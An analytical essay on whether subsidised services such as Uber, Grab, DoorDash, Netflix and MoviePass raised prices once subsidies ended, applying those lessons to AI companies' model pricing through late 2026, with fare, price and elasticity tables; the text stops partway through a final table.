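Uber's and Lyft's fares rose a lot, mostly during a shortage of drivers two years after the companies went public, and the rise was much larger than the earlier subsidy. Ride-hailing is nevertheless the usual example of a service that was cheap until its investors wanted a return. The cinema subscription MoviePass collapsed before it could raise its price, while cloud companies cut prices for a decade and earned good profits.

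### Uber and Lyft in the United States

The companies fought their early price war in San Francisco. According to *Case—Calyber*, a teaching case about shared rides, Uber offered a $5 flat fare there after both companies launched shared rides in 2014. Uber's software struggled to match riders, and passengers without a match got a private ride at the shared price.

Uber (2019) gave worldwide figures for its subsidies in its listing prospectus, including those for meal deliveries, which it counts as trips. "Driver pay above the fare" covers cases where, for example, a passenger pays $10 and the driver receives $7 plus $4 in bonuses, so Uber loses $1.

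| Worldwide | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer discounts, promotions, refunds and credits | $0.62 billion | $0.95 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Driver pay above the fare | $0.51 billion | $0.53 billion | $0.84 billion |
| Both, per trip | $0.62 | $0.40 | $0.43 |
| Operating loss per trip | $1.66 | $1.09 | $0.58 |
| Operating loss as a share of bookings | 16% | 12% | 6% |

In 2018 Uber could have covered its operating loss with a 6% rise in what customers paid, if none had left. That figure is an average across some 700 cities, and the subsidy was probably much larger in places where Uber was new or had a strong rival. Given the average, though, it is still hard to believe that American fares doubled just to end the subsidy.

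Uber's monthly customers rose from 45 million at the end of 2016 to 91 million two years later. When it listed in spring 2019, Uber led Lyft by more than $9 billion in revenue and at least 60 million users, according to *Uber's IPO Filing Shows How Much of a Lead It Has* (Abril, 2019). Much of that lead came from outside the United States. Lyft had about 35% of the US market.

Neither company stopped discounting as soon as it went public. Uber's operating loss rose from $478 million in the first quarter of 2018 to over $1 billion in the first quarter of 2019. Uber reported that in the fourth quarter of 2019 it kept over two percentage points more of each ride's price than a year before, or about 40 cents on a $20 fare. Its rides business made $742 million that quarter before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. Rides were therefore profitable on that measure before the pandemic,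 after only a small increase in Uber's share of the fare.

Popular Science's *Why your Uber and Lyft rides keep getting more expensive* cites data showing that rides cost 92% more in July 2021 than in January 2018, and that most of the increase came in 2020 and 2021. Passengers had returned after the lockdowns faster than drivers had. In Fox Business' *Ride share prices for Uber, Lyft continue to spike nationwide*, an analyst at Rakuten Intelligence, which collected the price data, called the increase "a classic case of supply and demand".

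Fares kept rising after the shortage. Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026) reports that the average American fare rose 9.6% in 2025, from $21.58 to $23.66. In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 ride-hailing and delivery customers, 60.4% said they had cut back. People often report larger changes than they make, and Uber's worldwide trips grew from 5.2 billion in 2018 to 11.3 billion in 2024.

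Free switching between Uber and Lyft hasn't kept their prices equal, and many riders don't seem to compare them. NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* matched 2,238 New York trips in February 2025 and found that the two apps' quotes for the same ride differed by about $3.50 on average, or 14% of the fare. A rider who always took the cheaper quote would save about $1.75 a trip compared with one who picked an app at random. Gaps this wide would be hard to maintain if most riders checked both apps.

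Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, $1.1 billion, and another $2.8 billion in 2024. Although prices rose, by the end of 2024 these profits had recovered only about 13% of the roughly $29 billion in operating losses that investors funded from 2016 to 2022, without allowing for the time value of money. Lyft made its first annual profit, about $23 million, in 2024.

### Grab and Uber in Singapore

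The best evidence on what happens when a subsidised rival leaves comes from Singapore. On 26 March 2018 Uber sold its South-East Asian business to Grab, its main competitor there, for a 27.5% stake in Grab. The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS) investigated, with access to both companies' internal plans and monthly data.

CCCS's *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018) redacts the size of the discounts but reports that the average discount per trip was larger between January 2017 and March 2018 than in the previous sixteen months or so. Competition was therefore still intense when Uber sold its business to Grab. Uber and Grab's combined share of rides booked through an app or by phone rose from under 10% at the start of 2014 to between 80% and 90% three years later, while the taxi company ComfortDelGro's share fell from more than 90% to less than 30%.

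The authority compared Grab's effective fare, after discounts, in each month with March 2018.

| Month | Rise in Grab's effective fare since March |
| --- | --- |
| April 2018 | 0–5% |
| May 2018 | 5–10% |
| June 2018 | 10–15% |
| July 2018 | 10–15% |

From mid-April an interim order stopped Grab from raising its base fares, so it raised the effective fare by cutting discounts. Cutting a discount from 20% to 10%, for example, raises the effective fare by 12.5%.

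Grab and Uber argued that fares were unsustainably low and would have risen even without their deal. CCCS responded using Grab's own projections of how much money it would need with and without the deal. The projection without the deal already allowed for a gradual end to discounts. CCCS divided the difference in funding by the expected number of trips and concluded that the deal itself would raise effective fares by 20–30% up to 2021. The calculation assumes that Grab would have spent all the extra money on discounts and bonuses. Grab objected that some of the money was for its payments business, but its payments budget was the same in both projections. Discounts had also fallen faster in the four months after the deal than in the three months before.

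Grab's monthly rides were 30–40% higher in May to July than in the first quarter, while taxi companies saw no similar increase. Uber had been at least half Grab's size, so Grab would have grown by at least 50% if it had gained every Uber passenger. Some Uber passengers probably switched to buses, trains or street taxis, or travelled less. CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018) put Grab's share at about 80% after the deal. CCCS fined both companies, ordered Grab to keep its earlier pricing formula, and banned contracts that tied drivers to Grab. Uber appealed and lost in December 2020, according to CCCS (2021).

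The Indonesian company Gojek entered Singapore within a year. Grab did not report a quarterly profit until the end of 2023, and it made a loss for 2024 as a whole. Losing a rival let Grab raise fares within weeks but did not make it profitable, partly because it was still competing in other countries and building new businesses.

### Food delivery

Delivery apps charge restaurants as well as customers. In an example from Uber's prospectus, a customer orders $18 of food and pays a $4 delivery fee. The restaurant gets $13.50, the driver gets $6, and Uber keeps $2.50. The delivery fee doesn't cover the driver's pay, so the rest comes from the restaurant's $4.50 commission.

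DoorDash, the largest American food-delivery app, lost $667 million in 2019 on 263 million orders, or about $2.50 an order. Its share of US delivery sales rose from 18% in January 2018 to 50% in October 2020, and to about two-thirds by 2024. Including advertising income, it kept 11.0% of the value of orders in 2019 and 13.4% in 2024. On a $30 order, that is an increase from $3.30 to about $4.

Several cities capped restaurant commissions at about 15% during the pandemic, and DoorDash responded by adding customer fees in some of them. When New York and Seattle set minimum pay for delivery workers in 2023 and 2024, the apps again added fees. These increases came from regulation and wages, so a forecaster who counted them as an attempt to recover earlier subsidies would overstate DoorDash's power over prices.

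Customers kept ordering, and DoorDash delivered 2.6 billion orders in 2024, almost ten times as many as in 2019. It also made its first annual profit that year, $123 million. Uber Eats lost $461 million on Uber's adjusted measure in the last quarter of 2019, even though its share of each order's value was over three percentage points higher than a year earlier. Two years later, it made a small profit on the same measure.

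### Netflix and other streaming services

Netflix has raised prices more steadily than any other company here. It made an accounting profit for most of the time it was growing, but because of its spending on programmes it paid out far more cash than it took in, $3.3 billion more in 2019 alone. Its subscribers grew from about 20 million in 2010 to more than 300 million at the end of 2024.

Netflix's ad-free American plan that allows two screens at once cost $7.99 a month in late 2010, $9.99 in 2015, $13.99 in 2020 and $17.99 in January 2025. Its price rose 125%, while consumer prices in general rose about 45%. In 2023, Netflix also raised the effective price for some households by charging $7.99 a month for each person outside the home who shared their account.

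Netflix lost few subscribers after its price rises in 2011 and 2022. In 2011 it split its DVD and streaming plans, which raised the price of having both by 60%, and lost 800,000 of its 24.6 million American subscribers in one quarter. In January 2022 it raised the price of its two-screen plan by 11%, and over the next six months it lost 2.6% of its subscribers in the United States and Canada. If the 2022 price rise caused all of that loss, the price elasticity of demand over six months was about 0.25, but some people probably left for other reasons, such as the end of lockdowns.

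Netflix's direct cost of service fell from about $81 per subscriber in 2019 to $75 in 2024, while its operating margin rose from 13% to 27%, so higher costs alone don't explain its price rises. A loss of competition doesn't explain them either, because Disney, Apple and others launched rival services in these years. But those services carry different programmes, so a household that wants a particular series can't get it by switching.

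Disney+ is closer to a classic subsidy. It launched in November 2019 at $6.99 a month and had 164 million subscribers worldwide within three years, but Disney's streaming business lost $4 billion in the year to autumn 2022. Investors had begun to punish streaming losses by then, and in December 2022 Disney raised the price of its ad-free plan from $7.99 to $10.99. It lost only about 300,000 of its 46.6 million American and Canadian subscribers in the next quarter. By October 2025 the price was $18.99, and the streaming business had made a profit of $1.3 billion in the year just ended.

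### Amazon Prime and Google Maps

Amazon launched Prime in 2005 at $79 a year for fast delivery. In 2013 it spent $3.5 billion more on shipping than it collected in delivery charges and Prime fees. It raised the American fee to $99 in 2014, $119 in 2018 and $139 in 2022. Amazon blamed fuel and transport costs for the first rise, and wages and transport costs for the last. Inflation would have taken $79 to about $117 by 2022, so the fee rose only about 19% in real terms, while Amazon added video, music and other benefits. Prime had more than 200 million members worldwide by 2021. Amazon recovered the subsidy mostly through the goods that members bought, so the fee is a poor measure of how much it recovered.

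Google raised the price of its maps service much faster. Website owners could use it free for up to 25,000 map views a day, and paid 50 cents per thousand views beyond that. In July 2018 Google began charging $7 per thousand for the first 100,000 views each month and $5.60 per thousand after that, less a $200 monthly credit. The monthly bill for a site with 10,000 views a day rose from nothing to about $1,620 ($700 for the first 100,000 views and $1,120 for the next 200,000, minus the credit).

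Google started charging heavy users of its maps in 2012, at $4 per thousand views. Several large customers moved to maps built on the free database OpenStreetMap, and Google cut the price to 50 cents within months. Some small developers also left after the 2018 price rise, but Google kept the new prices. By then many websites relied on Google's address search and business listings as well as its maps, which probably made leaving harder than in 2012. Google publishes no accounts for the service, so outsiders can't tell how many customers it lost or whether the service makes money.

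### MoviePass

In August 2017 MoviePass cut its American cinema subscription to $9.95 a month for up to one film a day. It paid cinemas the full ticket price (Fortune, 2018). *In the Matter of MoviePass, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, reports about 3.2 million subscribers by early 2018 and an average cash shortfall of $21.7 million a month. MoviePass (2018) said it accounted for about 6% of American box-office sales in the first half of 2018.

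Adding subscribers increased MoviePass's losses. Its owner, Helios and Matheson (2018), reported revenue of $73.3 million and a gross loss of $104.7 million for the second quarter, mostly from MoviePass. With about 3 million subscribers, that is roughly $8 in revenue and $20 in costs per subscriber each month. Subscribers saw an average of 2.22 films each in April, and the average American ticket cost about $9.

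On 31 July MoviePass announced a price increase to $14.95 a month, which would still have covered only 1.7 tickets. According to TheWrap (2018), the company dropped the increase and instead limited subscribers to three films a month at $9.95, which it said would affect only the 15% who saw four or more. For someone who had been seeing six films a month, the limit doubled the price per film from $1.66 to $3.32.

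MoviePass had already been limiting usage in ways it didn't admit. The FTC found that in April 2018 it cancelled the passwords of its 75,000 heaviest users, citing "suspicious activity", and a week later only half had been able to reset them. MoviePass also made about 450,000 frequent users photograph their ticket stubs, and later set secret spending limits for groups of subscribers. Films per subscriber fell to 0.77 in September. At that rate, the $9.95 subscription would have covered the tickets, but by then many people had little reason to subscribe.

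MoviePass's subscribers fell from more than 3 million to about 225,000, according to leaked data in Business Insider's *MoviePass' parent company says it lost over $266 million last year* (2019). The company went bankrupt in 2020 (Fortune, 2022). Some of its figures deserve caution. It cut its stated revenue for the first nine months of 2018 from $204.9 million to $198.3 million (Fortune, 2019), and the Department of Justice charged two executives with misleading investors about whether the $9.95 plan could last. MoviePass's former chief executive pleaded guilty in 2024 (Law360, *Ex-MoviePass CEO Admits $9.95 Plan Too Good To Be True*, 2024), and the former chief executive of its parent company pleaded guilty later (Slashdot, *MoviePass Ex-Chief Pleads Guilty To Fraud Over 'Unlimited' Cinema Scheme*).

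MoviePass could not lower its cost per ticket by selling more tickets. The cinemas that supplied it could also copy its service at lower cost. In June 2018 the cinema chain AMC launched its own plan at $19.95 for up to three films a week, and a subscriber in an otherwise empty seat cost AMC almost nothing.

### Industries that passed on their savings

Amazon's cloud storage cost 15 cents per gigabyte a month when it launched in 2006 and 2.3 cents at the end of 2016, a fall of 85%. Amazon's own costs were falling and rivals kept cutting prices too, so this was not a case of a subsidy ending. In March 2014 Google cut its cloud prices sharply, and Amazon followed the next day. Amazon remained the largest cloud provider, and its cloud business earned an operating margin of 37% on $108 billion of revenue in 2024.

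Prices eventually stopped falling. The list price of standard storage was still 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month in 2025, although disks had become cheaper, so the margin on storage probably grew. Leaving was also expensive. Until Amazon waived the transfer fee for departing customers in 2024, a customer who paid $2,300 a month to store 100 terabytes had to pay about $7,800 to transfer the data out.

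Long-distance telephone companies kept less of their savings. After the American telephone monopoly was broken up in 1984, the average price of a call between states fell from roughly 30 cents a minute to under 10 cents by the early 2000s. Call minutes more than tripled between 1985 and 2000. Most of the price cut came from a fall in the fees that long-distance companies paid local ones to connect each call, from about 17 cents a minute to about 2. AT&T's market share fell from 90% to under half, because customers could change company with a phone call. WorldCom, which owned AT&T's rival MCI, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, and a local telephone company bought AT&T in 2005.

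Solar panel makers had even less protection from competition. Governments paid most of the early subsidies through guaranteed prices for solar electricity. Panels cost about $4 per watt in 2008 and about 10 cents in 2024, while yearly installations grew from under 10 gigawatts to about 600. One company's panel can replace another's, so buyers got nearly all of the savings. LONGi, one of the largest makers, lost 8.6 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2024, the industry's biggest year for installations until then.

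### Lost competition, wages or investors

New York City requires ride-hailing companies to report each trip, so a rise in fares can be split roughly by cause. Vice reports a study of trips from February 2019 to April 2022, in which the median fare rose from $12.22 to $18.39 and median driver pay rose from $10.99 to $14.41. General inflation over the period was about 14%.

| Part of the $6.17 rise | Amount | Share |
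| --- | --- | --- |
| General inflation on the whole fare | $1.76 | 29% |
| Driver pay above inflation | $1.84 | 30% |
| Companies' share above inflation | $2.57 | 42% |

The companies' share of the fare rose from 9% to 20.7%. That probably overstates the underlying change, because February 2019 was the month New York's new driver pay rates began, and Uber told investors they had hurt its results in the city. The figures are also approximate because they come from subtracting one median from another. On these numbers, wages and inflation account for more than half of the rise in fares.

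The companies don't keep all of their share as profit, either. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports that Uber blames insurance for much of the growing gap between fares and driver pay, but treats insurance as only part of the explanation. Obi (2024), which runs a price-comparison app, found that Uber's New York prices rose 32.5% between mid-2020 and the end of 2023, while Lyft's rose 9%. City surcharges made up $5 of an average $30 fare. The two companies paid similar wages and taxes, so the difference suggests that Uber had more freedom to set prices. Consumer Reports (2026) tested 30 American routes and found that the companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber kept 22% of its ride bookings worldwide in 2018, but that figure comes from its global accounts and isn't directly comparable with the route test.

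Only the Singapore case allows a clean measurement of how losing a competitor affects prices, because a rival left on a known date and the authority could compare two plans made by the same company. The effect of investor pressure is harder to isolate. It seems to explain Uber's small change in late 2019 and Disney's larger one from 2022, since both came after investors had begun to demand profits and neither followed a rival's exit. Rivals can also all stop discounting without a merger or agreement. Uber told investors in 2019 that it would need to spend less on incentives if competitors cut theirs.

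### Why remembered cases mislead

People remember Uber and Netflix because millions of customers noticed their prices going up. Far fewer remember the ride-hailing company Sidecar (closed in 2015) or the meal-delivery start-ups Sprig (2017) and Munchery (2019). All three closed before they could raise prices on loyal customers. CCCS also mentions several new ride-hailing companies that left the market or failed to gain much of it.

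Six of the ten cases in the table below ended with clearly higher prices for the people who kept buying. Nobody has a full list of subsidised companies, so the true proportion is unknown, but it is almost certainly lower than a list of famous platforms suggests. For example, if the table left out twenty forgotten companies that closed without successfully raising prices, including them would lower the proportion from 60% to 20%.

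The choice of dates can also mislead. A comparison of American ride prices from January 2018 to July 2021 ends during a driver shortage. Uber's worldwide average fare fell 18% in 2017, mostly because the company was expanding in countries with lower fares, such as India.

### Costs, rivals and switching

| Case | Cost of serving one customer | Main rivals | Cost of switching | What prices did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
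| Uber and Lyft, United States | Rising | One each | Low, but many riders don't compare | Up about 50% in New York, 2019–2022 |
| Grab, Singapore | Probably flat over four months | From one to almost none | Low for riders, higher for tied drivers | Up 10–15% in four months |
| DoorDash | Rising with wages | Two or three | Low | Its share of each order up from 11.0% to 13.4% |
| Netflix and Disney+ | Flat at Netflix | Many, with different programmes | Low, but no exact substitute | Up 125% in 14 years and 172% in six |
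| Amazon Prime | Rising | Few | Moderate | Up 76% in 17 years, 19% after inflation |
| Google Maps | Probably falling | A few, with less data | High for some websites | Up as much as 14-fold |
| MoviePass | Flat, at the full ticket price | Cinemas' own plans | Almost none | Effective price up, then bankruptcy |
| Cloud storage | Falling | Two large ones | High | Down 85% in ten years, then flat |
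| Long-distance calls | Falling | Several | Low | Down by about two-thirds or more |
| Solar panels | Falling | Many | None | Down about 97% in 16 years |

Prices followed the trend in unit cost more closely than any other factor in the table. They fell in three of the four industries where costs were falling, and rose in all six where costs were flat or rising, although MoviePass then lost almost all its customers. High switching costs don't predict the direction of prices by themselves. Google Maps became much more expensive and cloud storage much cheaper, though customers would have found it hard to leave either. Cloud storage differed in having large rivals selling almost the same thing.

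Ten cases are very few for a table with three explanations, and they aren't independent, because Uber competed in three of the markets. Several of the cost entries, especially the one for Google Maps, are judgements. Only four cases had falling costs, and prices fell in three of them. A forecaster who started with no opinion and knew only this would put the chance of a price fall in a fifth such case at about two-thirds, with a 90% interval of 34% to 92% for the underlying rate.

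## Can AI companies raise their prices?

AI companies charge more for their best models than they did a year ago, but they have cut the price of most of their other models. In December 2025 OpenAI's flagship cost $1.75 per million input tokens, and its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8. Over the same year Anthropic cut the price of its mid-range Sonnet models by a third. A forecaster therefore needs one price trend for the best models, another for the rest, and an estimate of how many customers will switch to the best models.

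### List prices since 2025

The table gives list prices per million tokens, first for reading and then for writing. Most come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's own price list. The o3 price comes from *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), and the GPT-5.2 price from AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2*.

| Line | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | Early September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
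| OpenAI, top model | o3, $2 / $8 | GPT-5.2, $1.75 / $14 | GPT-6 Astra, $10 / $50 | GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI, Sol | not yet sold | not yet sold | GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 / $20 | GPT-6.2 Sol, $2 / $10 |
| Anthropic, Fable | not yet sold | not yet sold | Fable 5.1, $10 / $50 | Fable 5.2, $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4, $15 / $75 | Opus 4.5, $5 / $25 | Opus 5, $5 / $25 | Opus 5.5, $4 / $20 |
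| Anthropic, Sonnet | Sonnet 4, $3 / $15 | Sonnet 4.5, $3 / $15 | Sonnet 5, $2 / $10 | Sonnet 5.5, $2 / $10 |

The big price increases came from new model lines. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus 4.8, the best Opus model at the time, according to Finout. OpenAI then gave GPT-6 Astra the same price as Fable, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the price of the GPT-5.6 model it replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model, however, paid 2.5 times as much as before.

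Prices fell most for the cheapest models. eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026) lists Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

Google's prices have mostly gone up. Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* (2025) lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at $1.25 and $5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at $1.25 and $10. Gemini 4 Argon now costs $4 and $20. The cheaper Flash models went from $0.10 and $0.40 for version 2.0 to $0.30 and $2.50 for version 2.5. Google started from lower prices than Anthropic, and these increases have only brought Argon to the same price as Opus 5.5.

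Recent price cuts have been larger for agents than list prices show, because the companies have also lowered the price of rereading stored text. The table uses the earlier example of an agent task that makes 200 calls. Each call reads 30,000 tokens, of which 27,000 are repeated, and writes 1,000. The table leaves out the small surcharge for storing text.

| Models compared | Cost of the task before | Cost now | Fall in list price | Fall in cost of the task |
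| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | $21.40 | $13.88 | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | $21.40 | $14.96 | 20% | 30% |
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 | $10.70 | $7.48 | 20% | 30% |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | $4.28 | $3.74 | none | 13% |

Customers may still spend as much per task as before. A firm that paid $107 to run ten of these tasks on Opus 5 would now pay $106.80 to run five on Opus 5.5 and five on Fable 5.2. Something like this happened across the market in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant while the price of any given capability fell sharply. In the later journal version, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the benchmark score of the model behind the median token sold rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year.

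A new top model doesn't keep its price premium for long. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (eesel AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, within about two months of Fable 5, and described it as close to Fable 5 at half the price.

### Price rises announced in advance

The clearest price rise so far took effect on 1 December 2026, when Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20. Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reports that the cheaper overnight rates doubled too, while the smaller Neon and Hydrogen models kept their prices. Customers had notice, as EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) dates the Carbon announcement to 10 November. Google Cloud had given the lower price as a 50% credit on customers' spending, so its list price never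 changed. Nobody has published figures yet on how many customers left.

Anthropic cancelled a similar increase. It launched Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10, planned to raise the price to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026, and then made the introductory price permanent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 three weeks after the increase was due, so with the increase Sonnet 5 would have cost 50% more than a direct rival.

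OpenAI's next price increase applies only to its faster service, Ultrafast, which costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. This will raise the Ultrafast price of GPT-6.2 Astra from $24 and $120 to $48 and $240. Customers who pay three times the price for faster answers are probably the least sensitive to price, so their response will be a poor guide to how other customers would respond to an increase.

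### What the $600 million covers

Price cuts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million. According to Nolan, this includes contractual discounts as well as lower prices for new model versions, but Anthropic does not disclose how much each contributed. Without the cuts, revenue would have been about $17.56 billion, so customers paid on average 3.4% less for the same usage.

That is small compared with the list-price cuts. If the whole $600 million had come from a cut of one third, like the one from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the cut would have applied to usage worth $1.8 billion at the old price, about a tenth of the quarter's sales. Most customers probably saw no cut in the third quarter. The cut to Fable's price came on 9 November and Opus 5.5 seems to have come out after early September, so the fourth-quarter figure will probably be larger.

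A forecaster also can't use the figure to work out how much usage responds to price. Usage, measured at the old prices, rose 52% while the average price fell 3.4%. Dividing the first number by the second gives a price elasticity of about 15, which is implausibly high because most of the new usage came from customers who would have bought more anyway. With an elasticity of 1.1, a 3.4% price cut would have brought in about $640 million of extra usage. This would have roughly cancelled the $600 million, leaving more than $5 billion of growth unrelated to price.

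### How strongly usage responds to price

AI companies charge more for better models, and better models attract more usage, so comparing models can make price look almost irrelevant. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the marketplace OpenRouter, found that a model that is 10% cheaper has only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of about 0.06. The study interprets this as evidence that demand is relatively insensitive to price, but the result mostly reflects the higher quality of expensive models, so it would be a mistake to use 0.06 to forecast the effect of a price rise.

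Demirer and colleagues use a better method, comparing companies that sell the same open-weight model on OpenRouter at prices that change from day to day. When one seller's price moves relative to the others, the model's quality stays the same, so a change in usage is more likely to be a response to the price. They found an elasticity just above one for each combination of model and seller. They call their estimates preliminary and say they can't completely rule out bias from demand affecting prices.

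An elasticity just above one is low for sellers of an identical product, probably because customers react slowly. A developer may take weeks to notice a cheaper seller, and a company may take a year to build a product that is only viable at the lower price. Usage should respond more strongly over a year or two. But the estimate also includes customers who switched sellers, which doesn't add to total usage, so the short-run elasticity would be lower if every seller changed its price together.

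The next table shows what a 20% price rise does to two companies that each have $100 of revenue. The first spends 15% of its revenue on serving, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, and starts with a gross profit of $85. The second spends 60% and starts with a gross profit of $40.

| Price elasticity | Usage after the rise | Revenue | Gross profit, 15% serving cost | Gross profit, 60% serving cost |
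| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 99 | $119 | $104 | $59 |
| 1.1 | 82 | $98 | $86 | $49 |
| 2 | 69 | $83 | $73 | $42 |
| 4 | 48 | $58 | $51 | $29 |

At an elasticity of 1.1, the company with low serving costs gains almost nothing from the price rise, while the one with high serving costs increases its gross profit by about 23%, because it no longer serves customers who were barely profitable. If serving costs take a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic, OpenAI therefore has more reason to raise prices.

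A standard result in economics links the two numbers. A company that wants the most profit today should set its price so that

gross margin = 1 ÷ price elasticity of its own demand

A margin of 85% is therefore the most profitable when the elasticity is about 1.2, which is close to what Demirer and colleagues found. The match may be a coincidence, because their estimate covers other companies' models and Anthropic is also pricing for growth. But if Anthropic's customers are about that sensitive to price, it already charges roughly the most profitable price.

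The elasticity also depends on what rivals do. If Anthropic alone raises its prices, its customers use less and some switch to OpenAI, so the last two rows of the table are more realistic. If all the frontier companies raise prices within a few weeks of each other, customers have fewer alternatives, so the second row is more realistic.

### What holds prices down

Open-weight models are the cheapest alternative. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, and the number of companies running them for customers rose from 27 to 90 during 2025. Open-weight models have also become easier for cautious firms to buy. According to Sacra, the American provider Fireworks offers Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, with all processing in the United States and no data kept afterwards.

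Open-weight models never had more than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their share fell after August 2025. Even with 30% of tokens, at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would have taken only about 4% of spending. But they do limit prices for simple work. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model in which customers who value AI least move to the open-weight alternative and those who value it most stay. The company's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. This is close to what happened in 2026, when Sonnet's price fell by a third and Sol's by half, while Fable and Astra stayed at $10 and $50 until November.

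Changing supplier can take very little work. On OpenRouter, a developer can reach hundreds of models through one interface and name a substitute in case the first choice is unavailable. Demirer and colleagues put OpenRouter's fee at 5.5% of the credits a customer buys, so a firm that buys $10,000 of credits a month pays a $550 fee. The share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud that used several models in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

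Most of those firms still send more than 90% of their usage to one model, which Demirer and colleagues take as a sign of experimenting. An experiment can come before a move, however, and some recent moves were large:

| Date | What customers did |
| --- | --- |
| During 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter by tokens at some point |
| April 2026 | More businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, in data from the payments company Ramp |
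| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, ranked third on OpenRouter and Claude Opus 5 ninth |
| November 2026 | Spellbook, which makes legal software, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI, according to *Forbes* |

The April figure comes from Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and the other 2026 entries come from Sacra. The August ranking matters less for revenue than it seems because Anthropic charged 25 times as much per token for Opus 5 as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Luna.

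Spellbook left Anthropic after the launch of Claude for Legal, which competes with Spellbook's contract-review product, and not because of price. As Anthropic sells more finished products, more of its API customers will have a reason to leave. Cursor is a larger example, and it now has its own model, built on one from Moonshot.

Google can also fund low prices from its advertising profits, but it doubled the price of Argon, which suggests that it wants revenue from its best models too or is short of chips.

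### What lets companies charge more

The strongest support for higher prices is that customers pay them when a model is clearly better. PitchBook (2026) compares models by the cost of a finished task, calculated as the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. Its example task reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, which costs $1.20 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs 90 cents, so it is cheaper on token costs alone, although PitchBook concludes that it is not. PitchBook's conclusion holds if noticing each of the two failed attempts takes more than 15 cents of an employee's time. At $60 an hour, that is nine seconds.

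OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-6 Astra, which it says finishes tasks with fewer tokens and retries. The argument is strongest for programming, legal work and other jobs where mistakes are expensive. For translation and role-play, Demirer and colleagues found that customers mostly choose much weaker models.

Agents may also make it harder for customers to switch providers. A firm that has connected Claude to its documents, written instructions for its recurring tasks and trained its staff would have to redo some of that work after switching. But Anthropic built its connections on an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, and rivals' models can use the same connections. The instructions are mostly plain text, which another model can read. Checking that the new model does the work as reliably would take longer, and a firm that runs hundreds of automated tasks might need months.

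There is some evidence that customers stay with one company's models without a contract. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took usage mostly from earlier Sonnets and hardly any from other companies. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which followed three releases on OpenRouter between January and April 2025, also found lasting demand despite apparently low switching costs. But it found that customers adopt a better model within a few weeks, so loyalty lasts only as long as the company keeps up with its competitors. Neither study tested whether customers would stay if prices rose, since Anthropic charged the same $3 and $15 per million input and output tokens for each new Sonnet.

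Long contracts give AI companies limited protection. Anthropic has $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, about ten weeks of sales at its third-quarter pace. It offers lower token prices in return for multi-year commitments, which keep customers but make it harder to raise their prices until the contracts end. Some customers don't want long contracts. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet in this market.

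Scarce compute is the best reason to expect higher prices soon. Suppose customers want 20% more usage than a company's chips can serve. With an elasticity of 1.1, the company could raise its prices by 18% and still sell everything it can produce. Such a rise would have been worth about $3 billion to Anthropic in its third quarter, more than five times its operating loss. Yet Anthropic cut prices that quarter, while it was paying $5.0 billion for short-term compute. It may have judged that new customers were worth more than the lost revenue, or feared that OpenAI would take them. Cheaper models can also need fewer chips per token, which leaves more capacity to sell. The compute shortage therefore did not raise prices for existing models in the quarter when it was most likely to.

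Few companies can supply the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89% of the revenue of AI start-ups, according to a headline in The Information, but this figure leaves out Google and Meta. Du measures concentration across the whole market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 when one company has the whole market. It fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal companies to about five. That is still few enough for each to watch the others' prices closely.

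They do seem to watch. In early December the prices of comparable models matched exactly:

| List price | Models |
| --- | --- |
| $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra |
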